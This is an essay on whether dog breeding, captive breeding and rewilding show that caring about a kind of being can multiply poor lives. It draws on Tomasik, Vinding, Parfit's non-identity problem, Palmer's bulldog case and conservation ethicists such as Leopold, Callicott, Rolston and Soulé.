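# Dog breeding, captive breeding and rewilding as precedents for concern that multiplies poor lives

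## The claim and what a precedent would have to show

Moral circle expansion is the widening of the range of beings whose interests people take into account. The image comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. Advocates now want the circle to include farmed animals, wild animals and, in the future, digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Most of them assume that a being benefits when people begin to care about it. A few writers warn that people who care about a new kind of being may bring more of that kind into existence, and that many of those added may have bad lives.

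Nobody can yet check the warning against digital minds, but it can be checked against what has happened to animals. People have long bred dogs for looks and companionship. Zoos and breeding centres raise wild species in captivity for display, as insurance against extinction, or for release. Rewilding projects restore land by letting natural processes run with little management, often with large animals present. In each of these practices, people value some kind of animal and affect how many of them exist. Whether the results support the warning depends on exactly what it claims and what an animal case must include to count as a precedent.

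### The argument

The best-known form of the warning comes from Brian Tomasik, who writes essays about reducing suffering in animals and possible future beings. Magnus Vinding (2018), in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, quotes Tomasik's remark that "more compassion by itself could increase suffering" and builds an argument around it. Tomasik gives two examples. Most people who care about wild animals in a general way conclude that wildlife habitats should stay as they are, which in Tomasik's view protects places full of suffering. People who come to care about digital sentience might want to create as many happy digital minds as possible and accept a greater risk of digital suffering. Vinding links to an essay on Tomasik's website with the address "the case for promoting suffering-focused ethics", which is probably the piece the site's index now lists as *Reasons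 to Promote Suffering-Focused Ethics*.

Tomasik's remark is about what people tend to conclude. Vinding adds that many widely held ethical positions favour larger populations of the beings inside the moral circle, provided their lives meet certain conditions, which are often loose. He cites classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering. Many of them count animals' interests and still think it good to breed animals for food if the animals' lives contain more good than bad.

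Vinding calculates that even a strict condition can permit a great deal of suffering when populations are huge. The calculation assumes a principle that accepts one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness, and a spacefaring civilisation that creates 10³⁰ beings over its history, each living a hundred years. Those beings live 10³² years in total, so the principle would permit more than 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering. Even if it required 10¹⁵ times as much happiness in exchange, it would still permit more than 10,000 billion years. The calculation shows how much the exchange rate matters at this scale, but it is not evidence that concern would cause anybody to create such a population, which is the part of the warning that animal precedents might help to assess.

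Vinding judges moral circle expansion "quite beneficial in expectation", though he considers the probability that a narrower circle would lead to less suffering for the excluded beings "seemingly low yet still significant". He kept that judgment when he reprinted the essay in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023). He recommends widening the circle and deepening concern for suffering at the same time. The call for deeper concern draws on suffering-focused ethics, which Knutsson and Vinding (2024) describe in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* as a family of views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering and not mere discomfort. Vinding thinks both changes are needed, because deep concern inside a narrow circle misses most sentient beings and shallow concern inside a wide one may leave its members to endure enormous suffering.

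Tomasik is more pessimistic in a longer treatment of the wildlife half of the claim, *Does the Animal-Rights Movement Encourage Wilderness Preservation?* (2013). He calls the animal movement plausibly "still net positive" but doubts whether most animal charities do more good than harm. He would rather campaign directly on wild-animal suffering. In a passage from 2017, he doubts even that approach, because a popular movement for wild animals might weaken into a general call to consider their interests, which most people would take as a reason to preserve habitat.

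### Kinds, poor lives and lives worth living

The argument conflates two attitudes that the animal cases will distinguish. One is valuing a kind, which means caring that a breed, a species or a type of being exists, or that it is plentiful. The other is caring how each member fares. A person can have either attitude without the other. A vet may care a great deal about the dog on the table and wish that nobody bred dogs of that sort. Tomasik draws a related distinction among animal advocates who defend wilderness. Some are what the philosopher J. Baird Callicott called humane moralists, who care about the happiness and suffering of individual animals and believe that wild animals do well. Others are deep ecologists, who value natural processes for their own sake. Evidence about how wild animals live could change a humane moralist's mind, but a deep ecologist could accept all of it and still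 defend the wilderness.

A life is worth living if its good experiences outweigh its bad ones for the one living it. A poor life is one with a lot of suffering, for example from disease or hunger. A poor life may still be worth living, since a dog with a painful chronic illness may on balance enjoy being alive. A classical utilitarian counts that dog's existence as a gain, though a smaller one than a healthy dog's. On many suffering-focused views, the dog's pleasures do not make up for its pain, or at least not if the pain is severe. So the same animals can support the warning on one ethical view but not on another.

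### Four links

A case supports the warning only if it shows four things:

1. People value a kind of being.
2. The number of those beings rises because people value the kind.
3. Many of the added lives are poor.
4. Concern for the kind fails to correct this.

A history missing any one of these conditions is not a precedent for concern that multiplies poor lives, though it may still be sad.

The first condition, valuing, is not met where numbers rose for some other reason, such as profit or indifference. Vinding puts the chickens and turkeys in factory farms in the tens of billions, and farmers raise them because people want meat and eggs, not out of concern for the birds. Their numbers show how far poor lives can multiply, but they aren't evidence about the dangers of caring. Some fears about the future also involve indifference. Tomasik, in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, worries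 that our descendants may make other planets habitable, or run simulations containing sentient creatures, "without giving much thought to the consequences for wild animals". That would be a failure to care, and the natural remedy is more compassion.

One objection to using dog breeding as a precedent is that wanting to own an animal is not moral concern. A person who buys a puppy may want company, a certain look, or what the neighbours have, whereas bringing a being into the moral circle means giving weight to its interests for its own sake. If buying a dog is only consumption, dog breeding belongs with chicken farming and the warning loses its most familiar example. One reply is that Tomasik never confined his worry to pure compassion. His essay on wilderness also mentions "generic 'nature lovers'" who put up bird feeders and stroll through national parks, and who might one day want rich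 virtual worlds in which to watch nature. Liking to have certain creatures around is part of what he fears. But this reply extends a warning about compassion to fondness, which advocates of a wider moral circle are not asking for. The evidence on owners will test the objection by showing whether they care about the health of the animals they choose, and whether that care changes what they buy.

The argument that valuing animals leads to more of them fails if concern leaves their numbers unchanged or lowers them. Tomasik himself points out that the correlation between animal advocacy and support for wilderness may not be causal. Animal advocates may defend wilderness because both causes are part of a wider set of liberal values, and a new advocate from another background might not adopt the rest of that set. Two experiments have tried to isolate the causal effect.

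Animal Charity Evaluators' *Does Animal Advocacy Messaging Influence Support for Policies Affecting Wild-animal Suffering?* describes the first, from 2016. Researchers randomly gave 612 people one of three leaflets, then asked their views on policies. One leaflet opposed eating meat because of cruelty to farmed animals, one opposed it on environmental grounds, and the third, a control, was about homeless shelters. Readers of the cruelty leaflet did not differ significantly from the control group in their willingness to pave over a wetland for a shopping mall or to invest in palm oil grown on burnt rainforest. Readers of both anti-meat leaflets were less keen than the control group on making Mars habitable and on running a vast simulation of Earth's history with "digital organisms" in it, which is the opposite of what Tomasik feared. The researchers had not committed to that comparison in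 advance, so it is only a hint. The simulation in the question was also meant to serve scientific curiosity, which is a different purpose from creating digital minds for their own happiness.

The follow-up, *Effects of Farmed Animal Advocacy Messaging on Attitudes* (Greig 2017), had a different result. Greig recruited about 600 new people and had all of them first read a paragraph suggesting that wild animals "may not have lives worth living". Those who then read the cruelty flyer wanted more habitat than those who read the environmental one, with average scores of 0.205 and −0.164. Greig had expected the reverse. The result does not clearly support Tomasik's claim, which compares people who care about animals with people who do not, because the cruelty group's average was not significantly different from the control group's, −0.038. Greig puts only a little weight on the study and wants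 to see it repeated. Both experiments measured opinions minutes after people read a leaflet, not the effects of years of caring about animals, so they do little to settle whether concern for animals leads to larger numbers of them.

Concern can also be a reason to create nobody. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a moratorium until 2050 on research that could lead to artificial consciousness, because the resulting minds might suffer. The blog essay *The Moral Circle, Suffering, and Artificial Suffering* mentions his proposal.

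For wild animals, the most disputed question is whether the added lives are poor. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Abolish Wilderness?*, environmentalists generally take it as self-evident that preserving wilderness promotes animal welfare. Tomasik (2016), in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, starts from the opposite premise, that most wild animals that are born have more bad experience than good. Michael Plant replied in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* that Tomasik overstates the case and understates how hard it is to compare happiness between individuals and species. If Plant is right, a growing population of wild animals cannot show that concern multiplied lives not worth living, because nobody can tell whether those lives are worth living. It could still show that concern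 multiplied poor lives in the weaker sense, since vets and ecologists can record evidence of starvation and disease.

Finally, people who value a kind may notice the harm and correct it through healthier breeding, better care, or settling for fewer animals. Tomasik offers himself as an example. He once endorsed flourishing wildlife, but changed his mind in 2005–2006 as he learned how much suffering nature contains. He also considers whether whole movements might follow the economists' Kuznets curve, on which a problem first grows and then shrinks as a society develops. Animal advocates would at first add to suffering by protecting habitat, then change course once they understood what life in the wild is like. He has little hope of this, because many animal-rights views would leave wild animals alone even if their lives were miserable on balance. A harm that concerned people end within a decade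 only weakly supports the warning, even if many animals suffered in the meantime. It also matters whether the people who valued the kind ended the harm themselves or outsiders forced them to.

### Would they have existed anyway?

Whether valuing a kind of animal raised its numbers depends on whether those animals, or others in their place, would have existed if people had not valued it. A rising count alone does not settle this.

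Some invented figures show why. Suppose that 1,000 households buy a puppy of a fashionable breed in one year. Had the breed never caught on, 900 of them would have bought some other dog and 100 would have gone without. A breed registry would record 1,000 new puppies, yet the fashion added only 100 dogs to the world. In the other 900 homes it changed which dog exists. If the fashionable breed is sickly, the number of poor lives may still have risen by far more than 100, because sickly dogs now stand where healthier ones would have stood. But "concern led people to create more beings" and "concern led people to create worse-off beings in place of better-off ones" are separate findings, and only the first is multiplication in Tomasik's sense. (Whether the swap wrongs any particular dog is a further puzzle, the non-identity problem: a choice that decides who will exist seems to harm no one.)

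The same question is harder to answer for land. Any place has a carrying capacity, the number of animals that its food and shelter can support over time, and if one species of grazer is absent, deer, rabbits or insects may eat the grass instead. Tomasik makes a similar comparison when he says that burning a rainforest looks bad for animals only if one considers just the immediate harm, since the fire also prevents the suffering of all the animals that would have lived there later. By the same reasoning, a full accounting has to include whatever lives on the cleared ground afterwards. Assessing a reserve or a release programme therefore requires both a count of the valued animals and an estimate of what would have lived on the same land without them, and how well.

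## Is it wrong to create an animal that will have a poor life?

If a breeder had chosen a different mating to get a healthier puppy, the result would have been a different dog, and the sickly puppy would never have existed. This complicates the natural thought that the breeder has harmed the sickly puppy, which critics of pedigree breeding often treat as obvious. In 2008 a spokesperson for the RSPCA, the British animal welfare charity, said that "breeding deformed and disabled animals is morally unjustifiable and has to stop", and in 2009 the BBC refused to broadcast the Crufts dog show.

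### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using human cases. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, retells one about two women. One is three months pregnant, and her fetus has a defect that a harmless pill would cure. The other has not yet conceived, but a temporary illness will give her child the same defect, incurably, unless she waits three months to conceive. Suppose the pregnant woman skips the pill and the other woman does not wait. Each has a disabled child whose life is still worth living. The pregnant woman's child can complain that the pill would have made her healthy, but the other child has no such complaint, because if her mother had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced somebody else. Parfit and Singer nevertheless judge that the two women act equally wrongly.

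Clare Palmer applies the problem to a bulldog from a line of champions in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?* (2012). The dog will probably have bad hips, skin trouble and difficulty breathing, and will die years earlier than the average mongrel. But the dog also has a good home and prompt veterinary care, and Palmer stipulates that its life contains more good than bad. Palmer counts an act as harmful if it makes an individual worse off than it would otherwise have been or creates an individual whose life is not worth living. Breeding the bulldog does neither, because its life is worth living and it could not have existed as anything but a bulldog. If an act is wrong only when it harms some individual, the breeder has done nothing wrong.

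Palmer then imagines a breeder who sells dogs that die of an untreatable disease at about two years old. The buyers are parents whose children soon tire of pets, and they would refuse a dog with a normal lifespan. Each dog's life is short but worth living, and the dog would not have existed without this trade. Many people would find the business outrageous, but it is hard to identify anyone it harms. Palmer shares the common intuition that breeding unhealthy animals is wrong when healthier ones are possible, and concludes that the theory needs improvement, not that such breeding is acceptable.

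### Where the wrong might lie

Perhaps an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody. On this impersonal view, we compare the world containing the bulldog with a world containing a healthier dog in her place, and the bulldog's world has more suffering and less happiness. Palmer finds this kind of explanation the most promising. It also deals well with a case that is a problem for the harm-based view. A scientist can breed mice that will develop cancer, or breed healthy mice and give them the same cancer with a drug. The suffering is identical and few people would see a moral difference, yet only the drugged mice are worse off than they would otherwise have been.

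The impersonal view has a drawback, however. On a version Palmer examines, which aims for the most pleasure and the least pain, the two-year dogs are good because each adds a worthwhile life and takes no other dog's place. If homes exist for them and for no other dogs, breeding them may even be a duty. The general result, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, is that an enormous population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Palmer thinks that applying this to animals would probably require many more domesticated animals, and perhaps managing wild land to hold fewer carnivores and more herbivores. Vinding describes much the same programme when warning about ethical views that favour larger populations.

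A person can condemn the breeding of bulldogs because healthier dogs ought to exist instead, and still deny that an extra dog, however happy, makes the world better. *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (McMahan, 2025) relies on Parfit's distinction between same-number choices, in which the same number of individuals exist whatever one does, and different-number choices, in which the decision also affects how many exist. Choosing between a bulldog and a healthier dog is a same-number choice, while choosing between a dog that lives two years and no dog is a different-number choice. McMahan notes that Parfit never inferred from his view of same-number choices that there is a reason to create happy individuals. McMahan believes there is such a reason, but defends it separately.

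A life can also be so bad that creating it is wrong whatever the alternatives. *Exploring animal breeding through the lenses of authoritarian and liberal eugenics* (2023) proposes a rule against creating an animal if the evidence indicates that its life will contain more bad than good. Above that threshold, choosing the best possible offspring is praiseworthy but not obligatory. The rule would forbid the cruellest breeding, but it permits Palmer's bulldog, whose life is assumed to be worth living. The paper's case against breeding flat-faced animals therefore needs a further principle, adapted from the philosopher Hans Jonas, that people must act so that future animals can have "a worthy life". Whether that principle rules out such breeding depends on how good a life has to be to count as worthy.

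The philosopher Elizabeth Harman sets a more demanding standard. In her view, causing an individual pain, disease or deformity harms it, judged against the normal healthy state of its species. By this standard, breeding the bulldog does harm it. Palmer objects that dogs have no normal lifespan, since it varies with size and breed, and that the standard can shift. If enough people bought dogs that live only two years, dying at two would become normal and would no longer count as a harm. This is a problem for anyone worried about multiplying poor lives, because creating more of them would make creating each one less wrong.

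Other philosophers look at the character of whoever creates the animal. Thomas Hill argued that destroying part of nature can show a lack of admirable traits even if nobody can identify a being that it harms. Similarly, a family that wants its dog to die on schedule may lack the patience and commitment that keeping a dog requires. Palmer doubts that this settles the matter, since a defender could reply that the family has reasoned its way out of a groundless unease. The appeal to character works better against the bulldog's breeder, who could have produced a healthier dog but put a flat face ahead of a dog's comfort. However, this criticism relies on comparing the bulldog with the healthier dog, so it supplements the impersonal view and cannot replace it.

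Breeders also have duties to dogs that already exist, and breeding can clearly make these dogs worse off. Palmer mentions that a bulldog mother is likely to need a Caesarean because her puppies' heads may be too big for a natural birth. She existed before the mating and could have gone without the pregnancy and the surgery. In *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, Heikkinen (2025) similarly argues that farmers harm a dairy cow by repeatedly impregnating her, even if no calf can complain of being born. A puppy can also have a complaint about anything that happens to it after conception. For example, an owner makes it worse off by refusing it an operation that would ease its breathing.

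Finally, *Ethical Concerns about Fashionable Dog Breeding* (Menor-Campos, 2024) describes how selection for looks reduces genetic diversity and lets harmful genes accumulate, so that later generations of a breed are less healthy than earlier ones. This might be called harm to the breed, but a breed feels nothing, and the earlier and later dogs are different individuals. The philosopher Clark Wolf addresses the same problem for people by thinking of future people under a description, such as "whoever is alive then", as a will might leave a car to a couple's fourth child before that child exists. Palmer replies that this fails for bulldogs, because every dog that fits the description will have the troublesome features, which are the reason for breeding it. That is true of "our next bulldog", but a healthy mongrel could be "our next dog", so Wolf's idea helps somewhat in the case of buyers who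 would have taken another kind of dog. Even then, no particular dog has been made worse off. Unless a breed matters in its own right, as many conservationists believe a species does, saying that the breed is harmed only restates the impersonal comparison.

### The logic of the larder

The belief that a worthwhile life excuses whoever created it is much older than Palmer's paper, and is best known as a defense of eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since pigs would not exist if nobody ate them. Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animal rights, named this reasoning the logic of the larder and, in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914), mocked it as "an imaginary ante-natal choice in an imaginary ante-natal condition".

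Salt had two objections to the argument that an animal benefits from being brought into existence. In *The Sanctity of Life* he pointed out that defenders of blood sports had used it too. Fox-hunters, who valued the species, said that the fox would have died out in Britain if they had not "preserved" it for sport, and Sir Herbert Maxwell, defending pigeon-shooting in a debate in 1883, held that a blue rock pigeon would rather be a target than never exist. Salt also replied that if being born is a favour the animal must repay, people could justify any treatment at all, and that slave-breeders had made the same plea about human beings.

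His other objection was that nobody can compare existence with non-existence. A person must exist before preferring anything, and anyone who argues "as if from the abyss of the non-existent" talks nonsense. This objection goes too far, because it would also make it hard to say what is wrong with creating an animal whose whole life is agony. Heikkinen suggests that Stephen's side needs only the weaker claim that an animal has no complaint about being created if existing is not worse for it than never existing.

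Salt's point about mistreatment is stronger, but the philosopher Abelard Podgorski accepts it and still defends eating meat. A farmer who has bred a pig can treat it well, so the pig has a complaint if the farmer cages and kills it. Podgorski argues that a person buying pork affects only whether future pigs exist, so those pigs have no complaint against the buyer if their lives are worth living. Heikkinen rejects this defence, partly because the same reasoning would excuse a climate policy that left future generations far worse off than the different people who might have lived instead.

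Podgorski's division of blame has the strange consequence that breeding a dog that struggles to breathe is easier to excuse than keeping an animal in a small cage. A breeder cannot produce a bulldog and then give it a longer muzzle, so one who cares well for the dogs is in much the same position as the person buying pork.

### Replaceability

Singer discusses a utilitarian version of Stephen's argument, called replaceability, which holds that painlessly killing an animal is no loss overall if another animal that would not otherwise have existed takes its place and has an equally pleasant life. In a dialogue for J. M. Coetzee's *The Lives of Animals*, Singer asks what would be wrong with painlessly killing the family dog, Max, and replacing him with a puppy. United Poultry Concerns' *Can Killing an Animal Be Compensated For by the Creation of a New Animal?* objects that this makes Max incidental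 to his own death.

Whether a utilitarian must accept replaceability depends on whose welfare counts. The total view is that we should maximise the sum of welfare, even by creating beings who would not otherwise exist. The prior-existence view is that we should consider only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. Singer thinks the prior-existence view is inadequate because it cannot explain what was wrong with refusing to wait three months before conceiving. He tries to limit replaceability to animals that are conscious but have no sense of themselves as existing over time, though their pleasure and pain still count in full.

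Replaceability is a claim about killing, but it assumes that creating a happy life is good. Singer points out that, if so, it is presumably good to have as many happy beings as the planet can hold. Defenders of eating meat would then have to explain why nearly all humans should not make way for a much larger number of small, happy animals.

Singer also explores what he calls the debit view, which would avoid this result. On this view, a new unsatisfied preference is like a debt, and satisfying it merely clears the debt. That would explain why it is wrong to create a miserable child but not a duty to create a happy one. But nobody satisfies every preference, so the view implies that even the best life ends slightly in debt and that it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer avoids that conclusion by allowing that some things, perhaps including pleasure, love and knowledge,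 have value whether or not anyone prefers them. McMahan rejects the debit view altogether because it implies that satisfying a desire can never be positively good for the one who has it.

### The case against any more pets

Gary Francione, an American law professor, would end pet breeding even if every pet had a good life. In *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?*, published by Abolitionist Approach, he writes that he and his partner live with five rescued dogs and love them. Yet if only two dogs remained in the universe, and he could guarantee loving homes for all their descendants, he "would not hesitate for a second" to end pet-keeping. He thinks people should care for the domesticated animals that already exist but produce no more.

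Francione's main objection to breeding dogs is that it creates dependent animals. Humans have bred dogs to rely on them for food, water, exercise and everything else that matters to them, and dogs, unlike most children, never grow out of it. The law also treats pets as property, so an owner may have a healthy dog killed, but Francione would still oppose breeding dogs if the law changed. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka object in *Zoopolis* that treating dependence as a defect demeans disabled people who rely on others. Francione answers that societies try to prevent complete dependence among humans and to help dependent people live as independently as they wish, whereas breeders deliberately made dogs dependent so that they would be easier to control.

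Since Francione objects to the practice of domestication, he does not need to show that any dog is worse off for having been born, and the non-identity problem has little force against his argument. But a dog who enjoys living with people gains nothing from the end of its kind, and anyone who thinks dependence is harmless when the care is good has little reason to agree with him. Still, Francione cares a great deal about individual dogs without caring whether dogs continue to exist, which shows that concern for dogs need not lead to more of them.

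### A thousand dogs

An example shows where the main views disagree. Suppose a breeder can produce 1,000 dogs with a lifetime welfare of +2 each, 1,000 different, healthier dogs at +6 each, or no dogs. At zero, good and bad experiences balance exactly, so a dog at +2 has a poor life that is still worth living. Assume the choice does not affect anyone else's welfare.

On a harm-based view, the breeder does wrong only if some dog is worse off than it would otherwise have been or has a life not worth living. The total view adds up the welfare of all the dogs. A critical-level view does the same after subtracting a fixed amount from each life. With the level at +3, a dog at +2 contributes −1 and a dog at +6 contributes +3. On an asymmetric view, a bad life counts against creating the dog, but a good life does not count in favour. The table gives each view's verdict on this choice, on the same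 choice with −1 in place of +2, and on a choice where the healthier dogs are not available.

| View | +2, +6 or no dogs | −1, +6 or no dogs | +2 or no dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-based | All three permissible | −1 wrong, the others permissible | Both permissible |
| Total | +6 best (6,000), then +2 (2,000), then none (0) | +6 best (6,000), then none (0), then −1 (−1,000) | +2 better (2,000 against 0) |
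| Critical level at +3 | +6 best (3,000), then none (0), then +2 (−1,000) | +6 best (3,000), then none (0), then −1 (−4,000) | None better (0 against −1,000) |
| Asymmetric | All three permissible | −1 wrong, the others permissible | Both permissible |

When the breeder can choose between dogs at +2 and dogs at +6, the harm-based and asymmetric views give no reason against breeding the sicklier dogs, the same problem they face with bulldogs. A defender of the asymmetry can fix this by adding a conditional duty, an approach that Heikkinen associates with the philosopher Johann Frick. Under this duty, anyone who creates dogs should create the ones with the better lives, though nobody has to create any.

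If the sickly dogs' lives are scored at −1 instead of +2, breeding them is wrong on all four views. It is wrong on the harm-based view only because Palmer counts creating a life not worth living as a harm. If harm always required making an individual worse off than it would otherwise have been, and Salt were right that nobody can compare a life with non-existence, breeding even these dogs would not harm them.

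The views disagree most when breeding healthier dogs isn't an option, for instance because customers will buy only flat-faced ones. On the total view, the breeder should then produce the 1,000 dogs at +2, and keep producing more as long as their lives stay above zero and no one else is made worse off. A large enough number of dogs at +2 is even better than 1,000 dogs at +6, since 3,001 dogs at +2 have a total of 6,002 rather than 6,000. The harm-based and asymmetric views permit breeding any number of dogs at +2 but give no reason to breed any.

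Of the four views, only the critical-level view rules out creating these dogs. But above its threshold, it still lets a larger number of dogs make up for a lower quality of life, so 30,001 dogs at +3.1 are better than 1,000 at +6. It also implies that creating one dog at −1, which counts as −4, is better than creating five dogs at +2, which together count as −5. Many suffering-focused thinkers would reject the scale because it lets pleasure cancel out pain.

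Real fashions for a breed involve both same-number and different-number choices. In the earlier example of 1,000 households, 900 bought the fashionable breed in place of some other dog, and 100 would otherwise have had no dog. If the fashionable dogs live at +2 and the dogs they displaced would have lived at +6, total welfare falls from 5,400 to 2,000. So the fashion makes things worse even on the total view, which is the most favourable of the four to adding extra dogs. It would have to add more than 1,800 dogs, instead of 100, to be an improvement on that view.

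## When conservation values the species over the animal

All four views in the breeder's example judge an outcome by how individual dogs fare. Conservationists usually judge by something larger, such as whether a species survives, an ecosystem keeps working or a place stays wild. Their targets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* shows, have included a species such as the spotted owl, a population of wild salmon, a stretch of coral reef, and heterozygosity, a measure of genetic variety. Neither a species nor a measure of genetic variety can go hungry as an owl can, so a person can value a kind of animal, make it more numerous and never ask how its members are doing. Several founders of this tradition knew that wild animals suffer, but thought conservation had a different aim.

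### The community and its members

The classic statement of this idea is *The Land Ethic* (1949), by the American forester Aldo Leopold. Leopold describes moral progress as a widening circle, as Singer later would, but Leopold's circle includes soils, waters and plants as well as animals. He asks for respect for the members of this community and for "the community as such". However, he judges acts only by their effect on the community. An act is right if it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong if it tends otherwise.

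Leopold thought wild creatures have a kind of right. Early in the twentieth century, when people feared that songbirds were disappearing, ornithologists argued on what he calls "distinctly shaky evidence" that insects would overrun everything without birds. He preferred to say that birds should continue "as a matter of biotic right". But this is a right to go on existing, "at least in spots" in a natural state, which a species can do with few members. It does not protect any particular bird from a hunter, and Leopold himself continued to hunt.

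Callicott's *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980) turned these remarks into a theory and set it against the animal movement. On this view, the good of the community determines what each member is worth. Rare animals such as the lynx deserve special care. Honey bees have a stronger claim than rabbits because more depends on them, although rabbits are psychologically more complex. The preciousness of an individual deer is "inversely proportional to the population" of its species, and where deer are damaging their surroundings, shooting one may be a duty.

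Taken literally, that formula bears on the warning about multiplying poor lives because it gives a larger population no more total value than a smaller one. If each deer in a population of N is worth k/N, for some constant k, all the deer together are worth k, whether there are 50 or 50,000. Callicott probably did not mean it so exactly, but anyone who thinks this way has a strong reason to prevent the last deer from dying and almost no reason to want a bigger herd.

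Callicott writes that pain is "primarily information" and that there is nothing bad about a wolf's feet hurting as she chases a caribou. He holds that animals in laboratories and on factory farms suffer no more than wild animals do from predation, disease, starvation and cold. He considers the farms immoral because they turn organisms into machines. Evidence that wild animals live miserable lives would therefore not change his mind. His argument about pain is weak, because pain can be useful and still be bad for the animal that feels it, and a starving deer in a snowbound forest cannot act on the information.

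Holmes Rolston, another American philosopher, places the value in the species itself. In *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995), he treats each organism as a token of a type and holds that "the type is more important than the token". When one rhododendron dies, another replaces it, and the species needs such deaths to adapt. Extinction ends the whole lineage and everything that might have descended from it, so Rolston calls it "superkilling". He concedes that a species cares about nothing and cannot itself be helped or hurt, but replies that a form of life millions of years in the making has value of its own, which people should not destroy without a very good reason. His argument is similar in structure to the impersonal view of the bulldog, except that he values lineages instead of happiness.

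The College of Charleston's notes on Rolston's 1985 paper give two of his examples. On one island, people killed hundreds of rabbits to protect a plant once thought extinct. Every year the US National Park Service lets hundreds of elk starve, but it would not let as many grizzly bears starve, though the suffering would be the same. As the notes point out, the Park Service assumes without argument that endangered species count for more.

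The American biologist Michael Soulé made the separation between species and individuals a principle of the new science of conservation biology. In *What Is Conservation Biology?* (1985), he sets out value judgments that he believes most conservationists share, including that the diversity of organisms is good, that evolution is good, and that the variety of life has value regardless of its use to people. He admits that nobody can prove them. He reasons that if diversity is good, the untimely extinction of a species is bad. Because populations consist of individuals, he then asks whether the same aversion should extend to the suffering and early deaths of individual animals, and decides that it should not. He argues that conservation protects natural processes, "not the welfare of individuals", and that evolution could not proceed without hunger, disease and predation. In his view, a biologist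 who finds an abandoned fledgling should recognise natural selection at work.

Soulé does not deny that people have duties to individual animals, but he thinks conservation and animal welfare are different projects that "should remain politically separate". His point that evolution needs some suffering does not show that it needs any particular famine or epidemic. He also counts culling and immunising wildlife among the measures that nature reserves now require, so he cannot object to interference as such.

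### Regan and Russow

The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan called this way of thinking "environmental fascism". *Inherit the Wasteland* quotes him alongside William Aiken, who claimed that an extreme version would require humans to "eliminate 90 percent of our numbers". *Ethical Theories and the Environment* explains that if people ought to kill a deer whenever the good of the community demands it, consistency requires them to kill humans on the same grounds, since humans are members too. Callicott had invited the charge by suggesting that there should perhaps be about twice as many people as bears, and by taking the misanthropy of environmentalists as a measure of how far they had stopped putting humans first.

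The charge is serious for anyone who thinks only the good of the community counts. It does not apply to Soulé, who adds a duty to preserve species to whatever duties people already have to individuals. Callicott also softened his position. In a later reply to the philosopher Dale Jamieson, he recalled urging the two camps in 1988 to "make common cause against a common enemy", the forces destroying the nonhuman world. That advice makes sense when a developer wants to drain a marsh, but it does not help the camps agree on what to do about a forest with too many deer.

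In a passage from *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), which the blog Animal Ethics reproduced in *Tom Regan on Endangered Species* (2012), Regan says that we should protect endangered animals because each one has a valid claim against poachers and people who would destroy its habitat, regardless of how many others of its species exist. He feared that campaigns for rare species would teach the public that trapping a common animal raises no serious moral question. He was worried about neglect of common animals, whereas Vinding and Tomasik worry about creating more animals. The rights Regan defends would also do little for a herd starving in a hard winter, since no person is violating those rights. Tomasik made a similar complaint about animal-rights views in general.

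Lilly-Marlene Russow's *Why Do Species Matter?* (1981) asks a more basic question. Manchester University's lecture slides *Species* list the cases she used to test possible answers. Red wolves and coyotes show how unclear the boundaries of a species can be. A new strain of laboratory rat would add variety, but few people would mourn its loss, which suggests that they do not value variety for its own sake. Père David's deer long survived only in captivity, which suggests that a species can matter without having a role in any ecosystem. Russow concluded that people value the beauty of individual animals, and value it more when the animals are rare because there are fewer chances to see them. According to the Blog of the APA's *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (2023), her position is that species do not matter in themselves.

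Russow returns the value to individual animals, but not to their welfare. A tiger can be magnificent to look at and still be wretched in its cage. On her account, the conservationist's motive seems a little like that of a person who buys a dog for its face. But rarity gives people who admire tigers a reason to prevent their extinction, and no obvious reason to want tigers everywhere. Rolston would say that she confuses the wonder people feel with the thing that deserves it. Even if he is right about what should motivate people, Russow may have correctly described what actually motivates them.

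### How to meet a target with miserable animals

Soulé gives several thresholds for a population's survival. Below about 10 to 30 animals, the risk of extinction through chance variation in births and deaths rises steeply. Inbreeding causes lasting damage at effective sizes below 50 to 100, and a population below a few hundred gradually loses genetic variation. The effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. It is usually smaller than the actual number of animals, because some never breed and others have many offspring.

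One captive-breeding target he discusses is to keep 90% of a population's original genetic variation for 200 years. In the standard model, a closed population of constant effective size N keeps a fraction (1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ of its variation after t generations. If a generation lasts ten years, 200 years is 20 generations, and N must be about 95. If it lasts two years, there are 100 generations, and N must be about 475. The calculation uses only the number of animals and how quickly they reproduce, so a bear that paces a concrete pen all day counts as much as a contented one if it breeds equally well. The target also gives a zoo no reason to keep more animals than the calculation requires, and delaying breeding lowers that number.

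Meeting the target might not require living animals. Soulé expected that nearly 2,000 species of large mammals and birds would need artificial help to avoid early extinction. He thought technology might eventually let people keep some, perhaps most, of them as frozen sperm, eggs and embryos. Frozen embryos preserve a great deal of genetic diversity without any suffering. Rolston would object that a zoo, let alone a freezer, cuts a species off from the habitat that shaped it.

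The target for a wild population is often a headcount. Suppose managers count 400 adult deer every spring in each of two reserves. In the first reserve, 200 fawns are born over the summer, and by the next spring 100 adults and 100 fawns have died, most of them from hunger. In the second, 50 fawns are born, and 40 adults and 10 fawns die. The surviving fawns replace the lost adults in both reserves, so both meet the target every year, but four times as many deer die in the first. A steady count shows only that births and deaths balance. A herd in which every animal is thin and full of parasites will hold its numbers as long as each female leaves, on average, one daughter that lives to breed.

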